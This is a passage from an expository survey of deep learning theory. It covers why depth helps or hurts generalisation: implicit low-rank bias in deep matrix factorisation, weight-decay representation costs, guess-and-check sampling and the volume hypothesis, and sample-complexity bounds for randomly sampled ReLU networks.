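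The two findings are compatible if the auxiliary network plays the same role in training as the later layers. An auxiliary network with hidden layers of its own can learn the complicated parts of the target, leaving the new layer to learn simpler features. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore exclude training with auxiliary networks from what they call layerwise training. This narrows their claim. Good features may require some trainable layers above them, but those layers need not be part of the final network.

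### Which results apply to trained shallow networks

Many lower bounds in this area apply to kernels, but a two-layer network that learns features can far outperform a kernel. The table shows which separations also apply to trained two-layer networks.

| Result | Target | Proved limit for one hidden layer | Covers trained two-layer ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and Lee, very small errors | Ball | Exponential width | Yes |
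| Safran and Lee, errors below 1/400 | Ball | Long running time for gradient descent | Only for smooth activation functions |
| Nichani and colleagues, ReLU | ReLU(xᵀAx) | Very large width or weights, if the error must shrink with d | Yes |
| Nichani and colleagues, polynomials | g(xᵀAx) | Kernel regime only | Conjectured |
| Dandi and colleagues | tanh(3h) | Kernels only | Heuristic argument and simulations |
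| Allen-Zhu and Li | Nested quadratics | Kernels, and units that compute polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ | No |

The limits that do cover trained networks all rest on representation, because they show that no two-layer network of moderate size and weights comes close enough to the target for training to find one. They don't explain the speech results of Ba and Caruana, whose two-layer student became about as accurate as deep networks when it learned from their outputs. A theorem that explained those results would need a target that a two-layer network can represent but fails to learn from labels, while a deeper network learns it from the same examples. Nichani and colleagues' conjecture about polynomials comes closer to this than any of the proved limits.

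The proofs' assumption that layers are trained in stages probably matters less than their assumptions about the inputs, since Dandi and colleagues obtained similar results when they trained all the layers together. Nichani and colleagues' argument works because xᵀAx is almost normally distributed for random points on a sphere, which makes the hidden quadratic stand out after one gradient step. Photographs have no such symmetry, so the argument doesn't establish what feature the same step would extract from CIFAR-10.

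## Training's preference for low rank and small norm

Depth could affect generalisation even when it doesn't let a network represent new functions. Many solutions fit the training data exactly, and extra layers might change which one training reaches. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, isolate this effect because they can represent the same functions at every depth if their layers are wide enough. Any change in their test error with depth must therefore come from training.

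### Filling in a matrix

Matrix completion turns this into a prediction task. The learner has to predict a matrix's hidden entries from its visible ones, as a film service predicts ratings from those its users have already given. The visible entries are the training set, and the error on the hidden entries is the test error.

Prediction is possible only if the matrix has some structure, and the usual assumption is low rank. We can write any matrix W as a sum

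W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term uᵣvᵣᵀ is a simple pattern made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row, and the singular value sᵣ is its strength. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 5, 975 numbers are enough to specify it.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) wrote W as a product of N matrices, W = W_N···W₂W₁, and trained all of them by gradient descent to fit the visible entries. This is a linear network with one hidden layer when N = 2 and two when N = 3. Every factor was 100 by 100, so the product could have any rank up to 100. The starting weights were small random values with a standard deviation of 0.001.

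With one factor (N = 1), every entry of W is a separate parameter, and the loss doesn't depend on the hidden ones. Training therefore fits the visible entries perfectly and leaves the hidden ones at their random starting values. With two or more factors, each weight affects many entries, so fitting the visible entries also changes the hidden ones.

### Why large components form first

Arora and colleagues proved that each singular value s of the product changes at the rate

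N·s^(2 − 2/N)·g

where g measures how steeply the loss falls as that component gets stronger. The case in which every matrix is a single number shows where the exponent comes from. If the N factors are equal and their product is s, each factor is s^(1/N). A small change in one factor changes the product by s^(1 − 1/N) times as much, so gradient descent moves each factor at the rate g·s^(1 − 1/N). That movement in turn changes the product at the rate g·s^(2 − 2/N), and there are N factors.

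For matrices, the proof assumes infinitely small steps and balanced initial weights, meaning that neighbouring factors satisfy Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ. Tiny random initial weights approximately meet this condition.

The third column of the table compares the growth rates of two singular values, 1 and 0.01, when g is the same for both. The last column follows two components that both start at 0.001, with g always half as large for the second, and gives the size of the second when the first reaches 1.

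| Matrices N | Exponent | Growth at s = 1 relative to s = 0.01 | Second component when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 464 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 | 0.0038 |

With N = 1, the second component ends up half as large as the first. With N = 2, the first grows a thousandfold while the second grows by a factor of only √1,000, or about 32. With N = 4, the second grows less than fourfold. If the strong components are enough to fit the visible entries, training stops while the weak ones are still close to zero, and the result has low rank.

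When N = 2 and g is equal, a component that is 100 times larger grows 100 times faster, so both components grow by the same percentage and the ratio between them stays the same. The factor of 100 therefore makes the shallow network's preference look stronger than it is. A difference in size alone increases the ratio only when there are three or more matrices.

Arora and colleagues used models of different depths to fill in the missing entries of random matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When few entries were visible, models of depth N = 3 and N = 4 predicted the hidden entries much more accurately than those of depth N = 2. With more visible entries, all three depths did well. Increasing the depth from 3 to 4 made no noticeable difference, so the gain came from the second hidden layer. On 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens collection, greater depth again produced a wider gap between a few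 large singular values and many small ones.

Making the starting weights two or four times smaller strengthened the preference for low rank in the shallow factorisation (N = 2) but had no visible effect with N = 3. Arora and colleagues thought the shallow factorisation might eventually match the deeper ones, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

Depth doesn't affect every linear network in this way. Earlier work proved that, under certain assumptions, a linear network with a single output that learns to separate two classes approaches the boundary with the widest margin, regardless of its number of layers. With many outputs, depth can have a larger effect than width. In *Identity Crisis* (2019), a linear network with three hidden layers and 2.5 million parameters behaved less like a single linear layer than did a network with a wide hidden layer and 3.2 million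 parameters.

### Why no norm describes the preference

In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data. By analogy, researchers conjectured that matrix factorisation finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the data. Arora and colleagues proved that this holds at every depth in a special case, so in that case factorising into three matrices instead of two gives the same solution.

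In their experiments with few visible entries, however, training led to a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, especially with N = 3. Effective rank is a smooth version of rank, defined as e^H, where H is the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to add up to 1. A matrix with k equal singular values has an effective rank of k, and the effective rank approaches 1 when one singular value dominates.

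Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found an example in which minimising norm conflicts with minimising rank. The matrix has rows (w, 1) and (1, 0), and w is hidden. The nuclear norm and other common norms are smallest at w = 0, where both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is 2. At w = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.06. Lowering the effective rank towards 1 requires w to grow without limit, and every norm grows with it.

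They proved that for every N of 2 or more, if the start is balanced and its product has a positive determinant, w grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. This condition holds with probability one half for common random starts. Under the growth law, a singular value changes ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never crosses zero and the determinant stays positive. But a perfect fit has a determinant of −1, so the network can only approach that fit by keeping a tiny value in the bottom right corner and making w larger than roughly the reciprocal of that value. When the loss (half the sum of the squared errors) is 0.0001, w must be at least 68 in size.

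This means that minimising one norm can't be the general explanation, and Zhao likewise describes the nuclear-norm conjecture as false in full generality. The effect also occurs with N = 2, so it doesn't distinguish deep networks from shallow ones. If the corner entry is small but nonzero, w can stay finite, although it may still be far larger than minimising any given norm would make it.

Real data contain noise, and adding noise to a low-rank matrix usually makes it full rank. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) therefore analyses when the low-rank phase of training persists despite small changes to the target matrix.

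### Weight decay as a cost on functions

The results so far are for gradient descent without any penalty on the weights. Weight decay explicitly penalises large weights, which in ReLU networks favours certain functions.

A hidden unit contributes v·ReLU(w·x) to the output. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by the same number changes the weights but not the function. The smallest value of v² + ‖w‖² over all such rescalings is 2|v|·‖w‖, so weight decay penalises each unit of a two-layer network in proportion to |v|·‖w‖. If the input is a single number, this product is the amount by which the unit changes the slope of the function. The total penalty is then proportional to the total change in slope, provided weight decay does not apply to the biases.

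The three networks that fitted the labels 1, −1 and 1 at the points 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 8, 26 and 1,250. A cheaper network is

2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(2 − x) − 1

which fits the same points with a V shape and costs 4. Weight decay thus favours the V over the wilder interpolating functions.

Parkinson and colleagues define a function's representation cost for any number of layers L, counting the output layer:

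R_L(f) = smallest possible ‖θ‖²/L among networks with L layers that compute f

Training an L-layer network of unlimited width with weight decay is equivalent to fitting the data with a penalty on R_L(f). Adding layers changes the penalty, even for functions that both the shallower and the deeper network can compute.

Linear networks again show how. The cost of a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, … is

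s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …

With L = 2, this penalty is the nuclear norm. As L grows, each nonzero singular value's contribution approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the rank. For example, two patterns of strength 1 each have a penalty of 1 at every depth. If the rows and columns of one are perpendicular to those of the other, their average has two singular values of ½, and its penalty is 1 with two layers, 1.26 with three and 1.41 with four. Deeper networks therefore penalise mixing unrelated patterns more heavily.

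Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks. With more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, some functions have representation costs within a given limit while their weighted average has a cost above it. A norm cannot behave this way, because the norm of an average never exceeds the larger of the two norms. They also proved that some functions have a finite cost with two hidden layers but not with one. These results describe which functions weight decay favours, but they don't show that gradient descent finds them. The sum of squared weights is only one way to define a cost for deep networks, and *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) compares it with several others.

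In very deep networks, the weight norm needed to represent a function is related to a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. The bottleneck rank of f is the smallest r for which f can reduce its input to r numbers and compute its output from them alone. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) found that weight decay in infinitely deep networks favours functions with low rank in a similar sense. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) found the same preference in residual networks under certain training settings. This preference would suit targets like g(xᵀAx), where the single number xᵀAx determines the label.

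*ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) added linear layers to a network with one layer of ReLU units. With weight decay, the extra layers biased training towards functions that depend on only a few directions in the input space. They improved predictions on artificial data with this structure when the number of examples was moderate.

### A target that needs large weights in a shallow network

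Weight decay can select a good solution only if good solutions have small weight norm. The target that Parkinson and colleagues used, a sawtooth function of the inner product of two d-dimensional unit vectors, takes about d¹⁵/ε² examples to learn with two hidden layers and exponentially many with one. Both numbers are explained by the weight norm that a network of each depth needs to represent the target.

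A network with two hidden layers can closely approximate the target with a representation cost of only about d^(5/2). For functions with representation cost at most M, the difference between test and training loss on n examples is at most about M³/√n. Setting M to d^(5/2) gives a bound of about d^(7.5)/√n, which is below ε once n exceeds d¹⁵/ε².

Unlimited width doesn't help a network with only one hidden layer. Parkinson and colleagues proved that a little over 3R²/ε² hidden units are enough to approximate any two-layer network of cost R to within ε. A function that needs exponentially many units must therefore have an exponential cost. In high dimensions, memorising the examples has a much lower cost, so a shallow network memorises them when training favours small weights. For d = 101 and a million examples, the probability is at least one half that some two-layer network fits them all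 with a cost of at most 79 million.

The converse result, that adding a second hidden layer never raises the number of examples needed from polynomial to exponential, is loose. The guarantee for the deeper network requires roughly the sixth power of the number of examples that the shallow one needs. If a two-layer network needs 1,000 examples, the guarantee for the deeper one requires at least 10¹⁸, so the theorem doesn't rule out the extra layer doing harm in practice.

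The target also becomes steeper as d grows. It is an open question whether a similar separation in the number of examples needed exists for functions of limited steepness.

### Low rank in trained nonlinear networks

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, looked for the same preference in ordinary nonlinear networks. A nonlinear function has no singular values, so they measured how similar the last hidden layer's outputs are for each pair of test inputs, and computed the effective rank of the resulting similarity matrix. *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (Huh, 2024) describes the experiments in full.

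Deeper networks had lower effective rank after training on small regression tasks, both with ReLU and with five other nonlinear activation functions. Deeper linear networks also had lower effective rank when trained with optimisers that don't use gradients, including evolutionary search. The difference between shallow and deep networks remained when the shallow networks started from the low-rank distribution of a 32-layer network. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger share of possible weight settings produces low-rank outputs in deep networks than in shallow ones. If so, the preference for low rank would not depend entirely on gradient descent.

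They then tested whether the preference helps on images by replacing individual layers with products of several linear layers. The nonlinear steps stayed the same, so the network could not represent any new functions. The table shows test accuracy when four linear layers replaced each original one on the CIFAR datasets, and when two did on ImageNet.

| Network | Dataset | Original | With extra linear layers |
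|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional and two fully connected layers | CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| The same | CIFAR-100 | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| ResNet, 10 layers | ImageNet | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | ImageNet | 67.3% | 67.7% |

The 6.5-point gain on CIFAR-100 is good evidence that extra layers can improve generalisation through training alone. The gain shrank in deeper networks, and with 34 layers or more the enlarged networks did worse than the originals.

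It is less clear whether low rank causes the gain. When Huh penalised effective rank directly on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 57.2%. A penalty on the nuclear norm gave 58.1%, one on the absolute size of the weights gave 60.0%, and doubling the linear layers gave 61.2%. If low rank alone were responsible, penalising it directly should have achieved more. Huh suggests that these penalties don't reproduce the combined effect of the extra layers and gradient descent. Extra linear layers also change the speed of training, which may account for some of the benefit.

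An earlier result on speech also counts against a simple version of the explanation. Ba and Caruana's widest shallow network had a narrow linear layer that limited the rank of its input weights to 250, but when trained on ordinary labels it made more errors than the network with three hidden layers.

*On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) notes that there is no generally accepted theory of how low rank helps generalisation. Its own bound on the error is proportional to the rank of the layers, but the bound also contains a constant raised to the power of the depth, so it doesn't show that deeper networks generalise better.

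*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks with just one hidden layer also learn low-rank weights. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues showed in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* that stochastic gradient descent and weight decay together push weight matrices towards low rank. The effect is stronger with smaller batches, larger steps or stronger weight decay. A difference in rank between two trained networks may therefore come from their training settings as well as their depth.

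### When low rank does harm

A preference for low rank helps only if the task has low rank. Huh et al. trained ReLU networks on linear regression tasks in which the true matrix had a rank between 1 and 64. Shallow networks fitted all the training data. Deeper networks fitted it less well as their depth and the task's rank increased. Huh et al. tried many training settings but could not rule out that a better optimiser would fit the data.

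The preference for low rank can also harm classification. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies a simplified classifier in which L linear layers follow a set of freely adjustable features. When the classifier is trained with the usual classification loss and no weight decay, its singular values follow nearly the same growth law as in matrix completion.

With K classes, the arrangement that spreads the class averages as far apart in angle as possible has rank K − 1. With weights of the same total size, a deep network can produce larger outputs at a lower rank. If a matrix has r equal singular values and its squared entries add up to 1, each singular value is 1/√r. Multiplying L + 1 aligned matrices of this kind gives a product of size r^(−L/2). For ten classes and L = 4, this is 1/81 at rank 9 and 1/9 at rank 3, so the outputs are nine times larger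 at rank 3. Larger outputs lower the training loss by making the predictions more confident, but a lower rank puts the classes closer together in angle. In the limit of infinite depth, the best solutions of a certain symmetric type place all the classes evenly around a circle. With ten classes, neighbours are then 36 degrees apart, compared with about 96 degrees at rank 9.

Garrod and colleagues also trained a 20-layer ResNet followed by extra fully connected ReLU layers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding more of these layers lowered the rank of the outputs, while greater width generally raised it. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, lower rank generally went with worse test accuracy.

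These findings seem to contradict the gains that Huh and colleagues obtained on images. Both results can hold if depth helps by removing directions the task doesn't need, but hurts once it starts to remove directions that separate the classes.

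## What randomly sampled networks show about architecture

If Huh and colleagues' conjecture about low rank is right, part of depth's effect comes from the architecture rather than the optimiser. One way to test this is to sample weights at random, without gradient descent, and keep only the networks that fit the training data. If deep and shallow networks sampled this way still generalise differently, the optimiser can't be the reason.

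### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, ran this test with a procedure they call guess and check:

1. Draw every weight at random.
2. Keep the network if it classifies every training example correctly. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat until enough networks fit, then measure their accuracy on new examples.

They used it to support the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space than those that generalise badly. If so, an optimiser needs no special preference for good solutions, because it is likely to find one without it. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, made a similar case using one convolutional network trained with 11 gradient methods and two methods that use no gradients. With all 13 methods,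 the network generalised far better than a linear model.

A short calculation shows how volume can lead to good predictions. Suppose that a share P of all weight settings fits the n training examples. A network with a test error above t gets n randomly drawn examples right with a probability of at most (1 − t)ⁿ. Among the networks that fit, the share with an error above t is therefore on average at most about

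(1 − t)ⁿ/P

If one random network in a million fits 100 examples, networks with an error above 20% make up at most 0.02% of those that fit. The number of parameters affects this bound only through P, the chance that a random network fits.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a more exact version of this argument to networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes merged into two groups. Direct sampling is practical only for very small sets of images, so they estimated P from a formula for very wide networks. For a fully connected network with one hidden layer, the upper limit on the test error was 51.8%, and the actual error was 34.1%. For a convolutional network with four hidden layers, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. The network with the lower limit also had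 the lower actual error, but both limits are close to the 50% error expected from guessing. The networks also differ in both depth and convolution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

Chiang and colleagues sampled networks directly. They used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images. A network of this size can fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the sampled networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

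That last comparison covers only networks with similar training losses, which Chiang and colleagues computed after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. In a slide presentation of the work, they note that gradient descent would do much better if networks were not grouped by loss, because most sampled networks have higher losses.

The training sets had to be tiny because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of training examples. Random guesses match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that such searches don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

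### The choice of initial weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the similarity between gradient descent and random sampling was largely due to the initial weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNet networks that correctly classified the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When gradient descent started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, its networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for random sampling. When it started from standard initial weights, which are smaller, the average rose to 96.3%.

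Large initial weights stop training early. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number but leaves every predicted class unchanged. Doubling the weights in five layers therefore makes the output 32 times larger. The usual classification loss has a slope of 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the output's margin in favour of the correct class. This slope is 0.27 for z = 1, but about 10⁻¹⁴ for z = 32. If a network with large weights happens to classify an example correctly, the loss on that example has almost no slope for training to use. Guess and check is unaffected because it depends only on the predicted classes.

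Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from sampled networks that already fitted all 16 images. Further training improved almost all of them, and they became about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary initial weights. The best solutions therefore fill only a small part of the space of fitting networks, and gradient descent moves towards them. This counts against a strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which the optimiser contributes almost nothing. The results are still consistent with a weaker form, because the sampled networks' 82.8% accuracy is far better than chance.

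### Wider and deeper samples

Peleg and Hein then varied width and depth in a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet. They used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images. They collected 100 networks that fitted the data for each training set and method, and repeated the experiment with four different training sets.

| Change to the network | Accuracy with gradient descent | Accuracy with random sampling | Chance that a random network fits |
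|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Rises | Stays about level | Stays about level |
| More depth | Stays level or falls | Falls | Falls |

Randomly sampled networks hardly gain from width, so its benefit comes from gradient descent. This fits Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that two-layer networks keep improving as they are made wider than fitting the data requires. Narrow networks can represent good solutions too. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalised well. Weights that would have worked therefore existed when the network was trained on fewer images, but gradient descent did not find them.

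Depth lowers the accuracy of randomly sampled networks, so Peleg and Hein call it a negative architectural bias. Gradient descent partly compensates for this on easy tasks. LeNet networks trained with gradient descent stayed about equally accurate on the digits 0 and 7 as depth increased, but on harder pairs their accuracy fell, as it did for the sampled networks.

Peleg and Hein do not conclude that depth is harmful in general. Deeper networks do well when they have enough data, and Peleg and Hein suspect that the same would be true of sampled networks, but sampling takes too much computation for them to check. Their training sets had about a thousandth as many images as the CIFAR-10 experiments in which depth helped.

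Comparing architectures at the same loss can also mislead, because the result depends on how the networks' outputs are scaled. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms, and found that wider sampled networks generalised better at the same loss. Peleg and Hein divided the output by its steepest slope at any training or test image, which relates more directly to the distance between an image and the boundary between the classes. With this scaling, wider sampled networks generalised worse at the same loss. Peleg and Hein therefore based their conclusions on average accuracy, which doesn't depend on the scaling.

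### Whether random deep networks compute simple functions

Peleg and Hein take the falling chance of a fit as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. Direct measurements of random ReLU networks don't support this.

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units and counted how often each function appeared. By their estimate, the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. All the frequent functions were simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs.

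Increasing the number of hidden layers from zero to two made complex functions more common, probably because the network could represent more functions. Adding further layers shifted the distribution back towards simple functions.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random fully connected networks and evaluated each on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of each function by the frequency of the waves and the degree of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and by how well its outputs compress. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size they tried, and width made no difference.

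A deep ReLU network may instead fit less often because its random functions are too simple. Consider a very wide network without biases, and two inputs at right angles to each other. Each hidden layer makes the representations of the two inputs more alike, so the network becomes more likely to assign both to the same class:

| Hidden layers | Chance that both inputs get the same class |
|---|---|
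| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 84% |

A network that puts almost every image in the same class can't fit a training set with two classes. Peleg and Hein mention that random networks can favour constant predictions in this way. A smaller P also raises the formula's upper limit on the share of networks that fit but generalise badly, which is consistent with the lower accuracy of the deeper samples. This doesn't prove that a smaller P causes the lower accuracy, because the actual share may be below the limit.

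With other activation functions, depth can have the opposite effect. Teney and colleagues found that the complexity of random networks rose sharply with depth and weight size when the units used a sine, a Gaussian or the S-shaped tanh function. Residual connections kept complexity low at every depth.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh networks to test whether the preference for simple functions affects generalisation. With large enough random weights, these networks become chaotic, meaning that each layer enlarges small differences between inputs. If each layer made a difference 1.2 times larger, ten layers would make it about six times larger. Increasing the initial weights therefore weakens the preference for simplicity without changing the architecture or the data.

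Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer networks to fit half of the 128 inputs exactly and tested them on the other half. Networks with large initial weights made many more errors than those with smaller ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

Even with a strong preference for simplicity, random networks may mostly compute complex functions, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), a random network is about a thousand (2¹⁰) times more likely to have a complexity of 100 than one near zero. In the networks with large weights, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average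 function, but most networks still computed complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues then trained tanh networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Every network fitted its training data perfectly, but larger initial weights and more layers each pushed the networks further into the chaotic regime and increased their test error. Here, added depth harmed generalisation through the architecture's inductive bias. This doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, whose bias towards simplicity barely changes with the size of the weights.

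A preference for simple functions helps only when the target is simple. Teney and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers falls in the lower half of a repeating cycle of length 10, 7 or 4. With shorter cycles, the label changes more often as the sum increases. The ReLU network generalised only on the version with the longest cycle. On the others, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units generalised on all three after the researchers adjusted the scale of the input to each unit.

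They also repeated Chiang and colleagues' experiment with a network designed to have no preference between low and high frequencies. Random sampling no longer found networks that generalised. The volume hypothesis therefore can't hold for all networks. Whether it holds depends on how the architecture translates weights into functions, which depth affects.

### Random matrix products

A theoretical result from 2025 on matrix factorisation seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. When the correct matrix has rank one, solutions sampled by guess and check do no better than chance as the factors become wider, but recover the matrix perfectly as the number of factors grows. The result for width is the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

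A matrix with rows (6, 2) and (3, 1) illustrates both effects. It has rank one because the second row is half the first. Suppose the 6 is hidden. In any rank-one matrix with these visible entries, the hidden entry times 1 must equal 2 times 3, so it must be 6.

The matrix is first written as a product of two random factors with m hidden units between them. Each entry is a sum of m random terms, and as m grows, the four entries behave increasingly like independent normal variables. Selecting the products that match the three visible entries then gives no information about the fourth, whose sampled values scatter around zero whatever the right answer is.

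A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound as more small matrices are multiplied together. For 2-by-2 matrices with independent normal entries, each additional factor typically halves the smaller singular value relative to the larger one. After 20 factors, the ratio is about one in a million, so the product has almost exactly rank one. If we also fix the overall size of the product, nearly all the products that match the visible entries have a hidden entry close to 6. In this linear setting, low rank becomes common as depth grows, even without gradient descent, as Huh and colleagues conjectured.

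Width has a different effect on sampled ReLU networks than on the matrix example because similar images produce similar outputs. According to the formula that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, a very wide random network's outputs for two images remain correlated, and the correlation depends on how alike the images are. A network that labels one picture of a 7 correctly is therefore more likely to label a similar one correctly. In the matrix example, the entries are uncorrelated, so a match on the visible entries gives no information about the hidden one.

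Depth has opposite effects in the two cases because the targets differ. The product of many random matrices tends toward rank one, which is the rank of the theorem's target. If the target had rank two, the same tendency would push sampled solutions away from it. Adding layers to a random ReLU network makes it more likely to put every image in one class, which hurts on a task with two classes.

The two tasks also differ in how much the data determine the solution. Once we know the matrix has rank one, three visible entries determine the fourth. Sixteen images of handwritten digits are consistent with many different classifiers, so the result depends much more on the network's inductive bias.

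Depth can also leave the average prediction of sampled networks unchanged. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) concerns linear networks that have normally distributed random weights and fit their data exactly. With a single output, such a network computes θ·x for an input x, where θ is the product of all its weight matrices. Random weights give θ no preferred direction at any depth, so depth affects only how the length of θ varies.

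The n training examples determine θ in n directions and leave it free in the others. By symmetry, the free part averages to zero, so the average prediction equals the prediction of the shortest θ that fits the data, regardless of the number of layers.

Only the scatter around this average depends on depth. With no hidden layers, θ varies in each free direction as much as it did without any data, for example with a variance of 1. In a network that is extremely deep relative to its width, the length of θ varies over so many orders of magnitude that the data effectively determine the scale. The variance in each free direction is then about a²/n, where a is the length of the part of θ that the data determine and n is the number of examples. If the true weights have an average square of 0.2, then a² is typically about 4 for 20 examples, which gives the correct variance of 0.2. The designer of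 such a deep network therefore doesn't have to choose the scale of the weights.

### Small networks inside large ones

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a guarantee for randomly sampled ReLU networks of any depth. Suppose that a small network with w units in each of d hidden layers reproduces the true function closely. Now draw a larger network, with W units in each of D layers, uniformly from all weight settings that lie between −M and M and fit the n training examples to within a tolerance τ. The probability that the sampled network is off by more than τ on a new input is then at most of order

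wdWD/n

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. The large network must have D ≥ d and W > w, and the training labels must be correct.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one in a great many ways:

- In each layer, w units carry out the small network's computation. The weights between them must stay close to the small network's weights, and any extra layers pass the result along.
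- The other W − w units receive strongly negative biases and almost no input from the first w, so they always output zero.
- All the weights on connections from these silent units can take any value, because they multiply zero.

If W = 1,000 and w = 10, only about 1% of the weights in a layer need particular values. Each constrained weight must lie in a small part of its range, say a fraction 1/q. About wW weights in each of the D layers are constrained, so the share of weight settings that fit the data satisfies

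P ≥ q^(−wWD), roughly

Substituting this into (1 − t)ⁿ/P shows that networks with an error above t become rare once t exceeds about wWD·ln(q)/n. The remaining factor d comes from ln(q), because the effect of a small weight change can grow through the small network's layers, so a deeper small network may need more precise weights. Earlier proofs of this kind required discrete weights, because exact copies of the small network have zero volume when weights are continuous.

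The bound depends on W rather than W², so it grows more slowly than the number of parameters as a network gets wider, but it is still too weak for realistic image networks. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the bound would exceed 100% even without its constants and logarithms.

Wrong labels weaken the bound further. Madhow and Wang let an adversary change m of the labels, which adds a term of order mWd/n. In the proof, the network stores the wrong labels in narrow spikes, about m/D per layer, so a deeper network needs fewer additional units in each layer. But if 1% of the labels are wrong and W is 100 or more, the added term alone reaches 100%.

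Doubling D doubles the bound when the small network stays the same. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so this doesn't show that extra layers increase the error. In the matrix example, sampled solutions improve as layers are added, while a bound of this form would grow.

Depth can also lower the bound by reducing the number of units the small network needs. Telgarsky's sawtooth with 1,048,576 straight pieces fits into a network with 20 hidden layers of two units each. If we sample a network with 20 layers of ten units, wdWD is 8,000. A shallow network needs more than a million units for the same sawtooth, which puts wdWD above 10¹². By the theorem, the deep network therefore needs fewer examples as well as fewer units. Adding more layers than the small network needs does not lower the bound further.

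This saving applies to a learner that is impossible to run in practice. With w = 2, W = 10 and D = 20, the proof constrains at least 400 weights. Even if each had a one-in-ten chance of falling in its permitted range, a random draw would satisfy all the constraints only once in 10⁴⁰⁰ attempts. Gradient descent is fast enough to run, but on such a fine sawtooth the gradient gives almost no information about which way to move the weights.

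## When more layers stop helping

A deep network can do worse than a shallower one for two reasons. Training may fail to fit the examples, in which case a high test error reflects poor optimisation. Or the deeper network may fit its training examples just as well but make more mistakes on new ones. Experiments that record both training and test error can distinguish these cases. Neyshabur's fully connected networks got worse with depth, but without training accuracies we can't tell which case applies.

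### Deeper networks that fit their data less well

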